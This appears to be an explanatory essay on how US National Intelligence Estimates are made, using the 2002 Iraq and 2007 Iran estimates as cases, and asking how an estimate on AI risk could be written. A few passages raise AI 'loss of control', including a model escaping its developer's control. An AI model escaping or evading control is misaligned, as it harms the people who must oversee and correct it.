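# A National Intelligence Estimate on AI risk: how governments could assess the threats that AI makes worse

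## What a National Intelligence Estimate is and how one is made

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the coordinated written judgement of the United States intelligence community on one question, including how the matter may develop. The community consists of 18 government organisations, among them the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau. One proposal is that they write an NIE on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It would give the whole government a single authoritative assessment of the threats that AI creates and of existing dangers, such as cyber attack, that AI makes more likely or worse. Officials used NIEs in a similar way during the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) that they took an agreed set of figures from the NIEs on Soviet strategic forces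 and used it to plan American forces and negotiate arms control treaties.

An NIE differs from three other documents. The President's Daily Brief gives the president current intelligence each day. The Annual Threat Assessment is an unclassified yearly summary of the main threats to the country, which the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the head of the intelligence community, gives to Congress. A net assessment compares one's own side with a rival's, including how each would respond to the other, whereas an NIE covers only foreign developments.

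The CIA's Office of National Estimates produced the first NIEs in 1950. One former intelligence officer, whose history the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* draws on, counted 1,500 estimates between 1950 and 1973. Senior specialists called National Intelligence Officers replaced the office in 1973, and in 1979 they became the National Intelligence Council (NIC), which has answered to the DNI since 2005. Best (2011), in *The National Intelligence Council*, put the NIC at about 18 senior analysts and policy experts.

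Most of them were secret, but the public list covers more than armies and missiles. Recent estimates on the *National Intelligence Council* page of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) include ones on Chinese activities in space, the economic effects of COVID-19, climate change and global health security. There is therefore precedent for an estimate on a technology, or on a danger with no single enemy behind it.

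### From request to release

A senior executive branch official, a senior military officer or the chair of a House or Senate committee can request an estimate. The NIC can also start one itself, and the DNI authorises the work in each case. Congress can also require an estimate by law, as it did for Iran in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2007. Administrations resist this. When a House bill for fiscal 2008 ordered an NIE on climate change, the Bush administration called the clause "a harmful precedent" and wanted such requests left to dialogue between the branches. House and Senate negotiators dropped the clause, noting that the DNI already had an assessment under way.

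The National Intelligence Officer for the subject then writes a concept paper, better known as the terms of reference, and sends it to the agencies for comment. It sets out the questions, the drafting assignments and the timetable. The choice of questions matters a good deal because drafters answer the ones they are given. Asking about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, would produce a very different estimate from asking how foreign states will use AI in cyber attacks, and would require different drafters.

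Next the officer picks a lead drafter, who may be an analyst at one of the agencies or an outside expert. Members of the NIC review the draft before anyone else sees it. This stage may produce little new thinking. The Congressional Research Service quotes a group of senior intelligence officials who reviewed the community's work on Iraq in mid-2004. They concluded that drafters are usually the analysts whose earlier papers the estimate draws on, so the work is mostly compiling old judgements and arguing over points of disagreement. If they were right, commissioning an NIE is a poor way to create expertise, and an AI estimate would have the same knowledge and gaps that the agencies already had about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

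The draft then goes to the agencies, whose specialists send comments. Representatives of the agencies meet to go through the whole text line by line. *National Intelligence Estimates*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, places this meeting after the NIC's own critique. Each representative has to accept a sentence, get it changed or object to it. The representatives also settle the confidence level for each key judgement, the term for a main conclusion at the front of an estimate.

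John McLaughlin, who was in charge of estimates as deputy director of central intelligence, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that estimates take a long time, that negotiation between agencies waters down the judgements and that the conclusions may duplicate papers already in circulation. The Congressional Research Service saw a benefit in the same negotiation, because it makes analysts confront and describe their differences, and policymakers need to know where experts disagree. An estimate can have both these faults and this benefit, and bland wording in the main text does less harm if the reader can see that two agencies disagreed about it.

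The draft then goes through two checks. First, the CIA's clandestine service reviews its sources to remove questionable ones, a step the community has required since its 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. Then experts inside the community read the text once more, and the NIC often adds a summary of what specialists outside government think. This second check matters more than its late place in the process suggests. The Congressional Research Service judged NIEs most valuable on subjects that depend on secret collection, or on trends that outsiders know little about. On broad subjects, such as how China might evolve over twenty years, it thought they might do no better than leading academics, whose work is openly criticized by other scholars. AI involves both kinds of subject. A foreign military's plans for a model are secret, but what the model can do is a technical question, and many of the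 people best placed to answer it work in companies and universities.

The NIC reviews the final draft and passes it to the National Intelligence Board. The DNI chairs the Board, whose members include the heads of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, and senior intelligence officials from the State Department, the Treasury, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. The chiefs of the military services' intelligence branches may attend when the subject concerns them, and the principal drafter may observe. Once the Board approves the text, the conclusions become the DNI's official position.

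The finished estimate goes to whoever asked for it, to the president and senior policymakers, and to the two congressional intelligence committees. The president or the DNI can declassify all or part of it. The public typically gets only the key judgements, and officials have never been comfortable with that. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, analysts judged with high confidence that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. The first finding got most of the attention. By the following spring, both the DNI and the chairman of the NIC opposed further public releases, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Officials later relented and released public estimates in the 2020s.

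### How long it takes, and what haste costs

In 2004, the Senate's intelligence committee described three rough schedules for drafting an estimate: two to three weeks on the fast track, four to eight weeks on the normal track, and two months or more on the long track. Careful work has taken much longer than two months. The Iran estimate took seventeen months and reportedly ran to about 140 pages, and drafters had to review it late in the process when new intelligence arrived in June 2007.

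The best evidence on the fast track comes from the analysts who wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq in about three weeks. Senate investigators interviewed them for *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* (2004), a chapter of the Select Committee on Intelligence's report. An analyst at the Department of Energy said the process normally takes four to six months, with several meetings and "lots of good scientific debate", and that this debate did not occur. A chemical weapons analyst at the CIA wanted to review the draft again after all the agencies had made their changes, but there was no time. Others regretted that the key judgements left out caveats that appeared in the main text. A State Department analyst who disagreed with a judgement about drones had not joined the Air Force's written objection to it, and attributed this to "the speed of the process". Much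 of the text came from papers that the agencies had already agreed on.

The hurried process therefore left out the second reading, the argument between specialists, some of the caveats and at least one dissent. The committee concluded that more time might have corrected minor inaccuracies, but that the deadline caused none of the fundamental flaws, and most of the analysts agreed that their main conclusions would have stayed the same. Earlier, the Office of National Estimates met urgent requests with short papers that kept the argument and supporting facts to a minimum. Choosing a schedule for an AI estimate is hard, because one that took seventeen months would describe systems that developers had long since replaced, while one that took three weeks would leave little time for the technical argument that the subject needs most.

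### Probability words and confidence levels

Estimates often use words such as "likely", and readers have long disagreed about what they mean. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts who express a probability in words to choose those words from one of two matching sets. ODNI first issued the directive in 2007, under a 2004 reform law, and revised it in 2015.

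| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable (improbably) | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable (probably) | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should use only one set of terms within a document, and if they mix the two sets they must add a note that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale runs from 1 to 99 per cent, so analysts can't use it to call a future event impossible or certain. "Likely" covers a wide range, from slightly above 50 per cent to 80 per cent.

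The bottom of the scale matters for AI because some of the dangers are improbable but enormous. The expected harm from such a danger is five times greater if its probability is one in twenty than if it is one in a hundred, yet both count as "remote". The scale has no term for anything rarer than one in a hundred. The directive also tells analysts to examine alternatives with particular care when an unlikely event would have a high impact. That helps, but an AI estimate that used only the standard words would still blur the cases people argue about most.

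A confidence level is a separate rating of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Suppose analysts judge that a certain criminal group will likely use AI to find new software flaws within a year, meaning a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. If they have only one informant of doubtful reliability and little idea of the group's skills, they would state in another sentence that they have low confidence in the judgement. The two statements are compatible, because the first gives the analysts' best estimate of the odds, while the second means that the estimate rests on little evidence and that one good report could move it a long way in either direction. By contrast, someone who has examined a coin can have high confidence that the odds of heads are even.

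Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) reproduces the NIC's own definitions of the confidence levels. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that there are serious concerns about the sources.

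Directive 203 contains no such definitions, and agencies have applied different criteria. It does bar analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confused the two. The two are never fully separate, though, because the quality of the evidence affects the probability as well as the confidence. An analyst who has low confidence in the evidence can't justify an extreme probability such as "almost certainly".

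### Sherman Kent and the long argument over numbers

The scale comes from the work of Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Board of National Estimates in the 1950s and 1960s. In "Words of Estimative Probability", a 1964 essay, Kent argued that the most important passages in intelligence writing concern things the other side keeps secret. The writer's knowledge of them is necessarily imperfect, and the writer has to show how imperfect. Kent thought writers could do this with exact odds or with ordinary words, and he proposed tying the words to ranges of odds. He called colleagues who welcomed the proposal "mathematicians" and those who preferred to choose their words freely "poets".

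In 1962 Kent's board wrongly judged that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. According to CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, the missiles were found only because the director of central intelligence overrode his analysts and pressed for reconnaissance flights. Kent later used the error as a lesson for younger analysts.

His vocabulary caught on slowly, and chiefly among the military. Daniel Graham, an Army officer who had served under Kent, became head of the Defense Intelligence Agency and had Kent's table printed inside the cover of its estimates. That version had five bands: "near impossibility", "improbable" (10 to 40 per cent), "even chance" (40 to 60), "probable" (60 to 90) and "near certainty". The people who read the reports pressed for actual numbers. Henry Kissinger complained to a government commission in January 1974 that the agencies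 did not give "quantified probabilities whenever possible", and senior Pentagon officials kept up the complaint for two years.

In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages on judgements in selected reports, along with a letter (A, B or C) for analysts' confidence in the source material. The agency then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 answered. A majority liked the percentages. Few liked the letters, though every major estimate now includes a three-step confidence rating. The agency dropped the letters and kept using the percentages until at least August 1977.

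Marchio could find no document that explains why the practice lapsed, but there are several likely causes. The officials who had demanded numbers left their posts. A CIA study based on 97 interviews in 1977 found little concern among readers about the traditional wording. Analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look more exact than it was. A former analyst at the agency added that some of his colleagues had too little training, and that nobody consistently checked how the judgements turned out. The lack of checking is the most serious of these problems, because without a record of which judgements proved right, "70 per cent" is no more informative than "likely".

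Individual estimates kept using their own scales. A 1983 NIE on the Soviet space programme used five steps, and at least four NIEs of the early 1990s gave betting odds or percentages. A common scale came only after the failure over Iraq. In 2005 the NIC began printing a page headed "What We Mean When We Say" in its estimates, and in 2015 ODNI added an adaptation of Kent's table to Directive 203, after a rewrite that Marchio had led.

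The argument over numerical probabilities continues. In 2011 the National Research Council, in a report for the DNI, urged the agencies to use them whenever possible, arguing that nobody can measure the accuracy of a vague forecast. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief objects that the official scale demands distinctions of five percentage points, which no human or machine can draw, and says that very few of the thousands of assessments he or she worked on used the scale. The complaint about precision is overstated, since most of the bands are 10 to 25 points wide and only those at the two ends are narrow. The complaint about neglect is harder to dismiss, because a shared vocabulary doesn't help readers if writers ignore it. As of September 2025 ODNI was considering a second revision of the directive, possibly with colours and shading to show degrees of uncertainty. In July 2026 the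 Federation of American Scientists' list of directives still showed the 2015 version as in force.

### Dissents, and the custom against policy advice

An agency that cannot accept a judgement may dissent by recording its disagreement in the estimate itself. Kent (1975) already listed formal dissent among the stages of producing an estimate. At that time, a representative who lost an argument in the drafting meetings could ask his chief to reopen it at the board of agency heads, whose decision was final. The CIA affirmed in a declassified review of the process that any member of the intelligence community could dissent from any or all parts of an estimate, and could also publish its own.

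Dissents traditionally go in a footnote, though they can also appear in the main text. The National Security Act requires the NIC to include alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", which leaves some discretion to the people whose draft is being disputed. Directive 203 is stricter and requires analysts to bring significant differences between agencies to the reader's attention. A commission that examined the Iraq failure worried that vague wording could hide cases in which the lone dissenting agency knew more about the subject than the majority. Since then, the DNI's office has tried to explain why agencies disagree as well as noting that they do. The number of agencies on each side would be a particularly bad guide on AI, because only one or two of the 18 organisations may have real technical knowledge.

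By custom, estimates do not recommend policy. Analysts may describe the probable results of several broad courses of action, but they do not choose among them, and they have traditionally treated the details of American plans as outside their remit. This is partly to protect their independence. Directive 203 forbids shaping a judgement to support a policy, and an analyst who had recommended a policy would have a stake in the evidence about it. There are also practical reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service, departments do not like to share sensitive plans with many analysts, and many plans depend on future legislation that analysts cannot foresee.

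The custom of confining estimates to foreign developments can mislead the people who rely on them. In late 1990 intelligence assessments (none of them an NIE) pointed to a war against Iraq of at least six months with heavy casualties. Several senators, including Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, voted against authorising the war largely on that basis. The ground war was over in days. A former committee staff member said afterwards that the senators had never received information about America's own forces, such as the plan to use stealth aircraft. They had not realised that they were seeing only half of the comparison. American actions matter even more in assessing AI, because many of the leading developers are American companies and the danger depends in part on what they and their government do. An estimate confined to foreign developments would have to treat those actions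 as background.

### The Council in late 2026

The NIC would write an AI estimate. In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, as DNI, dismissed its acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, and moved the Council from the CIA's offices to ODNI's. Her office presented this as part of an effort against the "weaponization" of intelligence, according to The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*. The staff of the President's Daily Brief made the same move that month, as Singman (2025) reported in *Gabbard moves presidential daily intelligence brief staff from CIA to ODNI*.

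A larger reorganisation followed in August 2025. ODNI (2025) announced that it would shrink by more than 40 per cent by the end of that fiscal year. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) gives a head count of nearly 2,000 in February and about 1,300 after the changes, a cut of roughly a third. ODNI kept the NIC and moved it to its main campus. Under the plan in ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, the NIC and the directorate it reports to, Mission Integration, were to take over core functions of three centres, which dealt with foreign influence campaigns, with weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and with cyber threats.

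The Strategic Futures Group, which every four years produced *Global Trends*, a forecast looking some two decades ahead, no longer exists. Neither does the External Research Council, which brought in outside advisers. Gabbard's office accused both of pushing partisan priorities into intelligence products, and concluded that a draft of the 2025 *Global Trends* broke the intelligence community's analytic standards. The changes would have a mixed effect on an AI estimate. Analysts of cyber attack and biological weapons, two of the fields in which people most fear AI's influence, now sit closer to the National Intelligence Council, but the unit responsible for looking decades ahead is gone, as is one of the channels to outside experts.

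Congress may change the arrangements again. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the Select Committee on Intelligence sent to the full chamber on 20 May 2026, would keep the NIC and amend the clause in its statute on hiring outside experts. Section 302 would repeal the law behind the National Intelligence *Management* Council, a separate body with a similar name. Section 301 would replace the deputy directors under the DNI with two assistant directors, one of them for mission integration. Section 303 would abolish several posts and bodies, including the Joint Intelligence Community Council and the intelligence community's chief data officer.

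Three other sections would bear directly on how analysts write an estimate:

- Section 603 would put most of Directive 203 into law. Analysts would have to use the directive's probability terms and, except in very short papers and the President's Daily Brief, include a section explaining their sources, uncertainties and assumptions. The rule that keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences is not in the bill.
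- Section 604 would bar the use of one of the community's central accounts to support joint analysis with non-profit bodies and think tanks that take money from foreign governments. Members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would be exempt.
- Section 609, in the summary that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026), would limit "national intelligence" to intelligence involving foreign threats to the United States.

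The last of these could matter most for AI. A foreign state that stole an American model, or used one to plan an attack, would clearly fall under the new definition. A model that escaped its developer's control in California, with no foreigner involved, would be much harder to fit under it.

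## The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons and the reforms after it

In October 2002, five months before American forces invaded Iraq, the intelligence community issued an NIE on the country's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Almost all of its main judgements were wrong. Two official inquiries later interviewed the analysts, read the underlying reports and traced the errors to their sources, so the public knows more about how this estimate was made than about almost any other. The estimate also led to many of the rules that the drafters of an AI estimate would have to follow.

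### The request and the drafting

Congress was already debating military action when four senators on the intelligence committee asked for the estimate. Richard Durbin wrote first, on 9 September 2002, to George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, who headed both the intelligence community and the CIA (the separate post of DNI came later). Bob Graham, Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin had also written by 17 September. Graham, who chaired the committee, also asked how willing Iraq's army was to fight, how an attack would affect neighbouring countries and how Saddam Hussein would respond.

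The agencies missed two chances to start earlier, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005). Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, led this presidential commission. In May the White House had asked the NIC for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, so analysts were writing a public version before anyone had asked for a classified one. In July the Senate committee had asked for an estimate on covert action that would include the weapons. The CIA's congressional office never passed that request on to the officer responsible, who said afterwards that he could have begun work then.

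The drafters had about three weeks to write the estimate. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), a draft went out on 23 September, the agencies' analysts argued over it in one all-day meeting on the 25th, and the board of agency heads approved it on 1 October. No outside experts read it. The NIC's vice-chairman told Senate staff that outsiders would only have supplied "an amen chorus", but a rocket engineer could have corrected one of the estimate's central claims.

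### What the agencies judged and what investigators found

The National Intelligence Estimate *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) was about 90 pages long, nearly twice the usual length. Its key judgements state near the top, without qualification, that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* records that two CIA analysts later told the Senate's investigators that "we assess" or "we judge" should have preceded this statement. According to the commission, such phrases disappeared from the key judgements while officials were making the secret and public papers consistent.

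The public paper stated its claims even more firmly than the secret estimate. The secret text opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the same sentence in the CIA's public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), begins "Iraq has continued". The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* underlines the wording that appeared only in the secret version.

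The House voted to authorise war on 10 October, by 296 to 133, and the Senate followed early the next day, by 77 to 23. Of the four senators who had asked for the estimate, only Feinstein voted in favour. Supporters of the war could cite the estimate as an authoritative text, but it cannot explain why the administration sought the vote, because that decision came before the estimate.

United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November and found no active programmes. Many American analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience and Iraqi deception. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, disagreed with the estimate on nearly every point.

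| Subject | What the agencies judged in 2002 | Confidence | What investigators found after the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade | Moderate (the State Department dissented) | Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991 |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons and mobile factories, and most of the programme was larger than before the 1991 Gulf War | High | No stockpiles and no mobile factories |
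| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | High that it had weapons | No substantial stockpiles and no credible sign of new production |
| Missiles | Some had ranges beyond the UN limit of 150 kilometres | High | The judgement was correct |

### The aluminium tubes

The nuclear judgement depended mainly on a purchase of metal tubes. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was seeking tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy called 7075-T6, and they obtained samples after a shipment was seized overseas. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the isotope a bomb needs. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were casings for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket, the Nasser. The agencies all agreed that Iraq could make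 centrifuges from the tubes but disagreed about whether it meant to.

The evidence that the tubes were for rockets was strong. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that its Nasser rockets used this alloy, and the new tubes had exactly the same dimensions as the old ones, including wall thickness. The Department of Energy had circulated those dimensions in August 2001. Yet the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's specialists in conventional weapons, told other agencies that the tubes were highly unlikely to be rocket casings, partly because the walls were too thick. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Nasser's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied the Nasser. The agency refused in early September 2002 because it already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

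It was less clear whether the tubes would make good centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium, but poorly. A prototype that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War had four to five times the capacity. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from the tubes to produce one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy pointed out that no country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run that many. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that the tubes resembled two old designs, named after the engineers Beams and Zippe. The department's experts answered that the walls were too thick for the Zippe design and that the Beams design had never got past a pilot plant.

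The two sides also read the circumstances of the purchase differently:

| Evidence | Why it suggested centrifuges | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Very exact manufacturing tolerances | Rockets do not need them | They did not match centrifuge needs either, and inexperienced engineers who copy a foreign design often over-specify |
| A price of up to $17.50 a tube | Iraq was paying a high price for something important | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the exact tolerances |
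| Purchases through intermediaries | Iraq was hiding a nuclear programme | Sanctions banned all military imports, so Iraq had to hide rocket parts too |
| Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets | It was a cover story | International inspectors found that it fitted what they saw in Iraq |

Once analysts had classed the rocket explanation as a cover story, they treated evidence for it as further evidence of deception. The commission concluded that the centrifuge theory "literally could not be disproved". The Iraq Survey Group later heard mundane explanations for the tolerances, namely that engineers wanted more accurate rockets and that some feared a demanding boss would blame them for failures.

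The estimate did contain the objections. The Energy Department's view appears in one bracketed sentence in the key judgements. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research has a longer dissent at the end of that section, with more in an annex. Its analysts accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep the means of producing them, but they saw no "compelling case" that he had restarted a full programme. They thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, citing the Energy Department's work, the huge quantity of tubes, how Iraq had tested them and how little it had done to keep the purchase secret.

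These dissents did not change the main judgement, partly because the process gave each agency equal weight. The National Security Agency and the agency that analyses satellite imagery sided with the CIA, so the centrifuge theory became the view of "most agencies". One senior official complained to the commission that the "FBI has the same vote as the DOE". The Air Force was also outnumbered when it argued that Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, though the Senate committee concluded that the evidence supported the Air Force's view better than the majority's.

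The Energy Department also undercut its own case against the tubes by agreeing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It based that judgement on other purchases, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes. The agencies therefore agreed on the conclusion but not on the evidence for it. A reader who trusted the Energy Department on the tubes and the CIA on everything else would have joined the State Department in not accepting the conclusion, but readers could not tell this from the phrase "most agencies".

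The African reports were soon discredited as well. They came from forged documents about a uranium sale by Niger. One of the documents dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The State Department's analysts had called the claims "highly dubious" in the annex.

Haste probably made the tubes dispute worse. In the weeks before the drafting session, a standing committee of the agencies' nuclear experts tried several times to meet about the tubes but never did. An AI estimate would raise many similar questions, because chips and models have both harmless and harmful uses. Analysts could again mistake agreement about what a country could do for evidence of what it intends.

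### Curveball

No agency dissented on biological weapons, and the fault lay in the evidence itself. In early 2000 an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, began to describe mobile biological agent factories that he claimed to have helped build. German intelligence questioned him and would not let the Americans do so. It passed his statements to the Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence branch, which sent out almost 100 reports by September 2001 without trying to check his background. Officials there told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts were responsible for deciding whether to believe him. The analysts could tell whether his story was technically plausible, but not whether he had been where he said.

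Earlier assessments had held that Iraq could have biological weapons. The 2002 estimate stated that it did, largely because of Curveball. The drafters attributed the claim about mobile factories to several sources, but the three besides Curveball had supplied only one report each. In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice that one of the three was a fabricator, but it had not withdrawn his report, and the drafters used it.

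There were also warnings about Curveball. An American officer who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it believed much of his account but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the lorries took, and analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them.

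In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the intelligence service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that the source was "crazy" and might be making things up. The division chief thought this was "no big deal", because he did not know how much of the case on biological weapons depended on Curveball. That December the division chief's staff argued against using Curveball's reports, but an analyst who considered them detailed and accurate won the argument. Nobody had told Secretary of State Colin Powell of the doubts when he presented the claim about mobile factories to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief says he warned John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, shortly before the speech, but McLaughlin does not remember any such conversation. The CIA did not question Curveball directly until March 2004, and it withdrew his reports that May.

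### What the two inquiries concluded

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that most of the key judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. The committee blamed "group think", in which members conform to what they think is the common view. No one had used the agencies' existing techniques for challenging assumptions, such as appointing a "red team" to argue the opposite case.

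The committee also described a fault it called layering. Analysts based the judgement that Iraq had added to its chemical stockpile on an assessment that it had been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They based that assessment on the presence of a type of tanker lorry that they regarded as a possible sign of such weapons. Each step was uncertain, but the estimate showed readers only the final judgement.

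The commission was more sympathetic to the analysts' starting point. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had lied to inspectors and had been much closer to a nuclear weapon in 1991 than the agencies had realised. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew that he had given up some of his weapons. It was reasonable to suspect that he had kept some, but analysts came to demand proof that he had not. Perhaps no one could have got the answer right, but the analysts could have told their readers that most of what they knew for certain dated from before 1991, which would have helped senators decide how to vote.

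### The reforms, and the Iran estimate of 2007

Some changes began before the commission reported. The NIC started requiring the agencies that collect intelligence to verify the sources used in an estimate, and it brought those agencies into the drafting from the start. In September 2004 the CIA began describing its informants more fully. Until then, analysts often could not tell whether several reports came from different informants or the same one.

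The intelligence reform law of December 2004 ordered the new DNI to make someone responsible for alternative analysis, the deliberate testing of other explanations. Directive 203 made such testing a standard for all analysis, and its companion, Directive 206, required analysts to cite their sources and describe the quality of those sources. The newer practice of explaining why agencies disagree might have exposed the conflict between the CIA and the Energy Department over the tubes.

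The 2007 estimate on Iran tested the new methods. In 2005 the agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. When new intelligence in 2007 suggested that Iran had stopped work on them in 2003, a team at the CIA examined whether Iran had planted the information. The drafters accepted the intelligence as genuine and reversed part of the earlier judgement. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole weapons programme, and the drafters put this reservation in the key judgements, next to the claim it qualified.

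The main finding has held up well. In December 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, with some further activity until 2009. That is a much better result than in 2002, but one success cannot prove that the reforms caused it.

The published key judgements of the 2007 estimate opened with Iran's halt to its nuclear weapons programme, and many readers took them to mean that the danger had passed. The United States had more trouble winning support for a third round of UN sanctions, which the Security Council adopted in March 2008. President George W. Bush wrote in his memoir that the estimate had tied his hands on military action.

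Critics objected above all to a definition in a footnote. It defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work. This excluded Iran's declared enrichment plants, which were still expanding and could provide the hardest part of a bomb to make. Mike McConnell, then the DNI, told the Senate in February 2008 that in hindsight he would have presented the point differently. The new rules had improved the handling of sources and doubts, but they did not prevent a misleading first sentence. A public AI estimate could fail in the same way if its opening line used a term such as "loss of control" and defined it only in a note.

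### Political pressure in 2002 and 2025

Both inquiries into the Iraq estimate looked for political pressure and found no evidence that it had changed any judgement. The WMD Commission questioned the analysts closely, and all of them denied changing a conclusion to please anyone. The commission also held that officials are entitled to press analysts hard about their evidence, even when they dislike the answer.

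This finding is narrower than it may sound, because it relies heavily on analysts' accounts of their own motives, and people can anticipate what their superiors want without receiving an order. Some of the analysts believed by September 2002 that war was inevitable. An Energy Department analyst denied that anyone had pressed his agency to agree that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but admitted that the agency had not wanted to disagree just before a war.

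The early inquiries also did not cover what politicians did with the intelligence. Daryl Kimball complained of this in the Arms Control Association's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Overlooks Handling of Iraq Intelligence*. The Senate committee had put that question off to a second phase. In 2008 it reported that the intelligence did not support some of officials' public claims, notably those about a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

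The clearest pressure the commission documented came from inside the CIA, after the invasion. An analyst who argued in late 2003 that Curveball was a fabricator said his office director accused him of "making waves", and that he later had to leave the unit. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of analysts in the CIA's weapons centre said some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. Across the CIA's analytic directorate, the figure was 23 per cent.

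In 2025 the NIC came into more direct conflict with elected officials. That March President Trump invoked a wartime law of 1798 to deport alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, on the grounds that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. In a memorandum dated 7 April, the NIC judged that the government was probably not directing the gang's operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly disagreed, because they believed some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. The memorandum became public on 5 May, and Gabbard dismissed the NIC's two leaders the following week. Her office told reporters that the two had opposed the president, but gave no examples.

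The New York Times then reported on emails in which Gabbard's acting chief of staff had asked for the document to be rewritten so that nobody could use it against her or the president. The analysts kept their main conclusion. None of this proves why the two officials lost their posts, but the emails show a senior political aide asking in writing for an assessment to be revised because of its political effect. Neither inquiry found evidence of that kind for 2002. Analysts asked to judge whether an administration's AI policy was adding to a danger would have reason to remember that request.

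Congress has since required the agencies to ask their staff about such problems. In July 2025 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) proposed that the head of every agency survey staff each year on analytic objectivity and send the results to the intelligence committees. A changed version became section 6305 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The act also orders NIEs on Chinese biotechnology and on the Western Hemisphere, but not on AI.

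Section 6305 creates an annual survey of the whole intelligence community and a second survey that runs for two years at five organisations, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency but not the CIA. The second survey asks analysts whether they see bias or politicisation, which kinds of product suffer most and whether they have reported their concerns. The section does not repeat the committee's requirement to send the results to Congress. The DNI also assigns the official responsible for the community-wide survey, so analysts who feel pressure from the DNI's office would be reporting it to someone the DNI chose.

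## The missile threat estimates of 1995 to 1999

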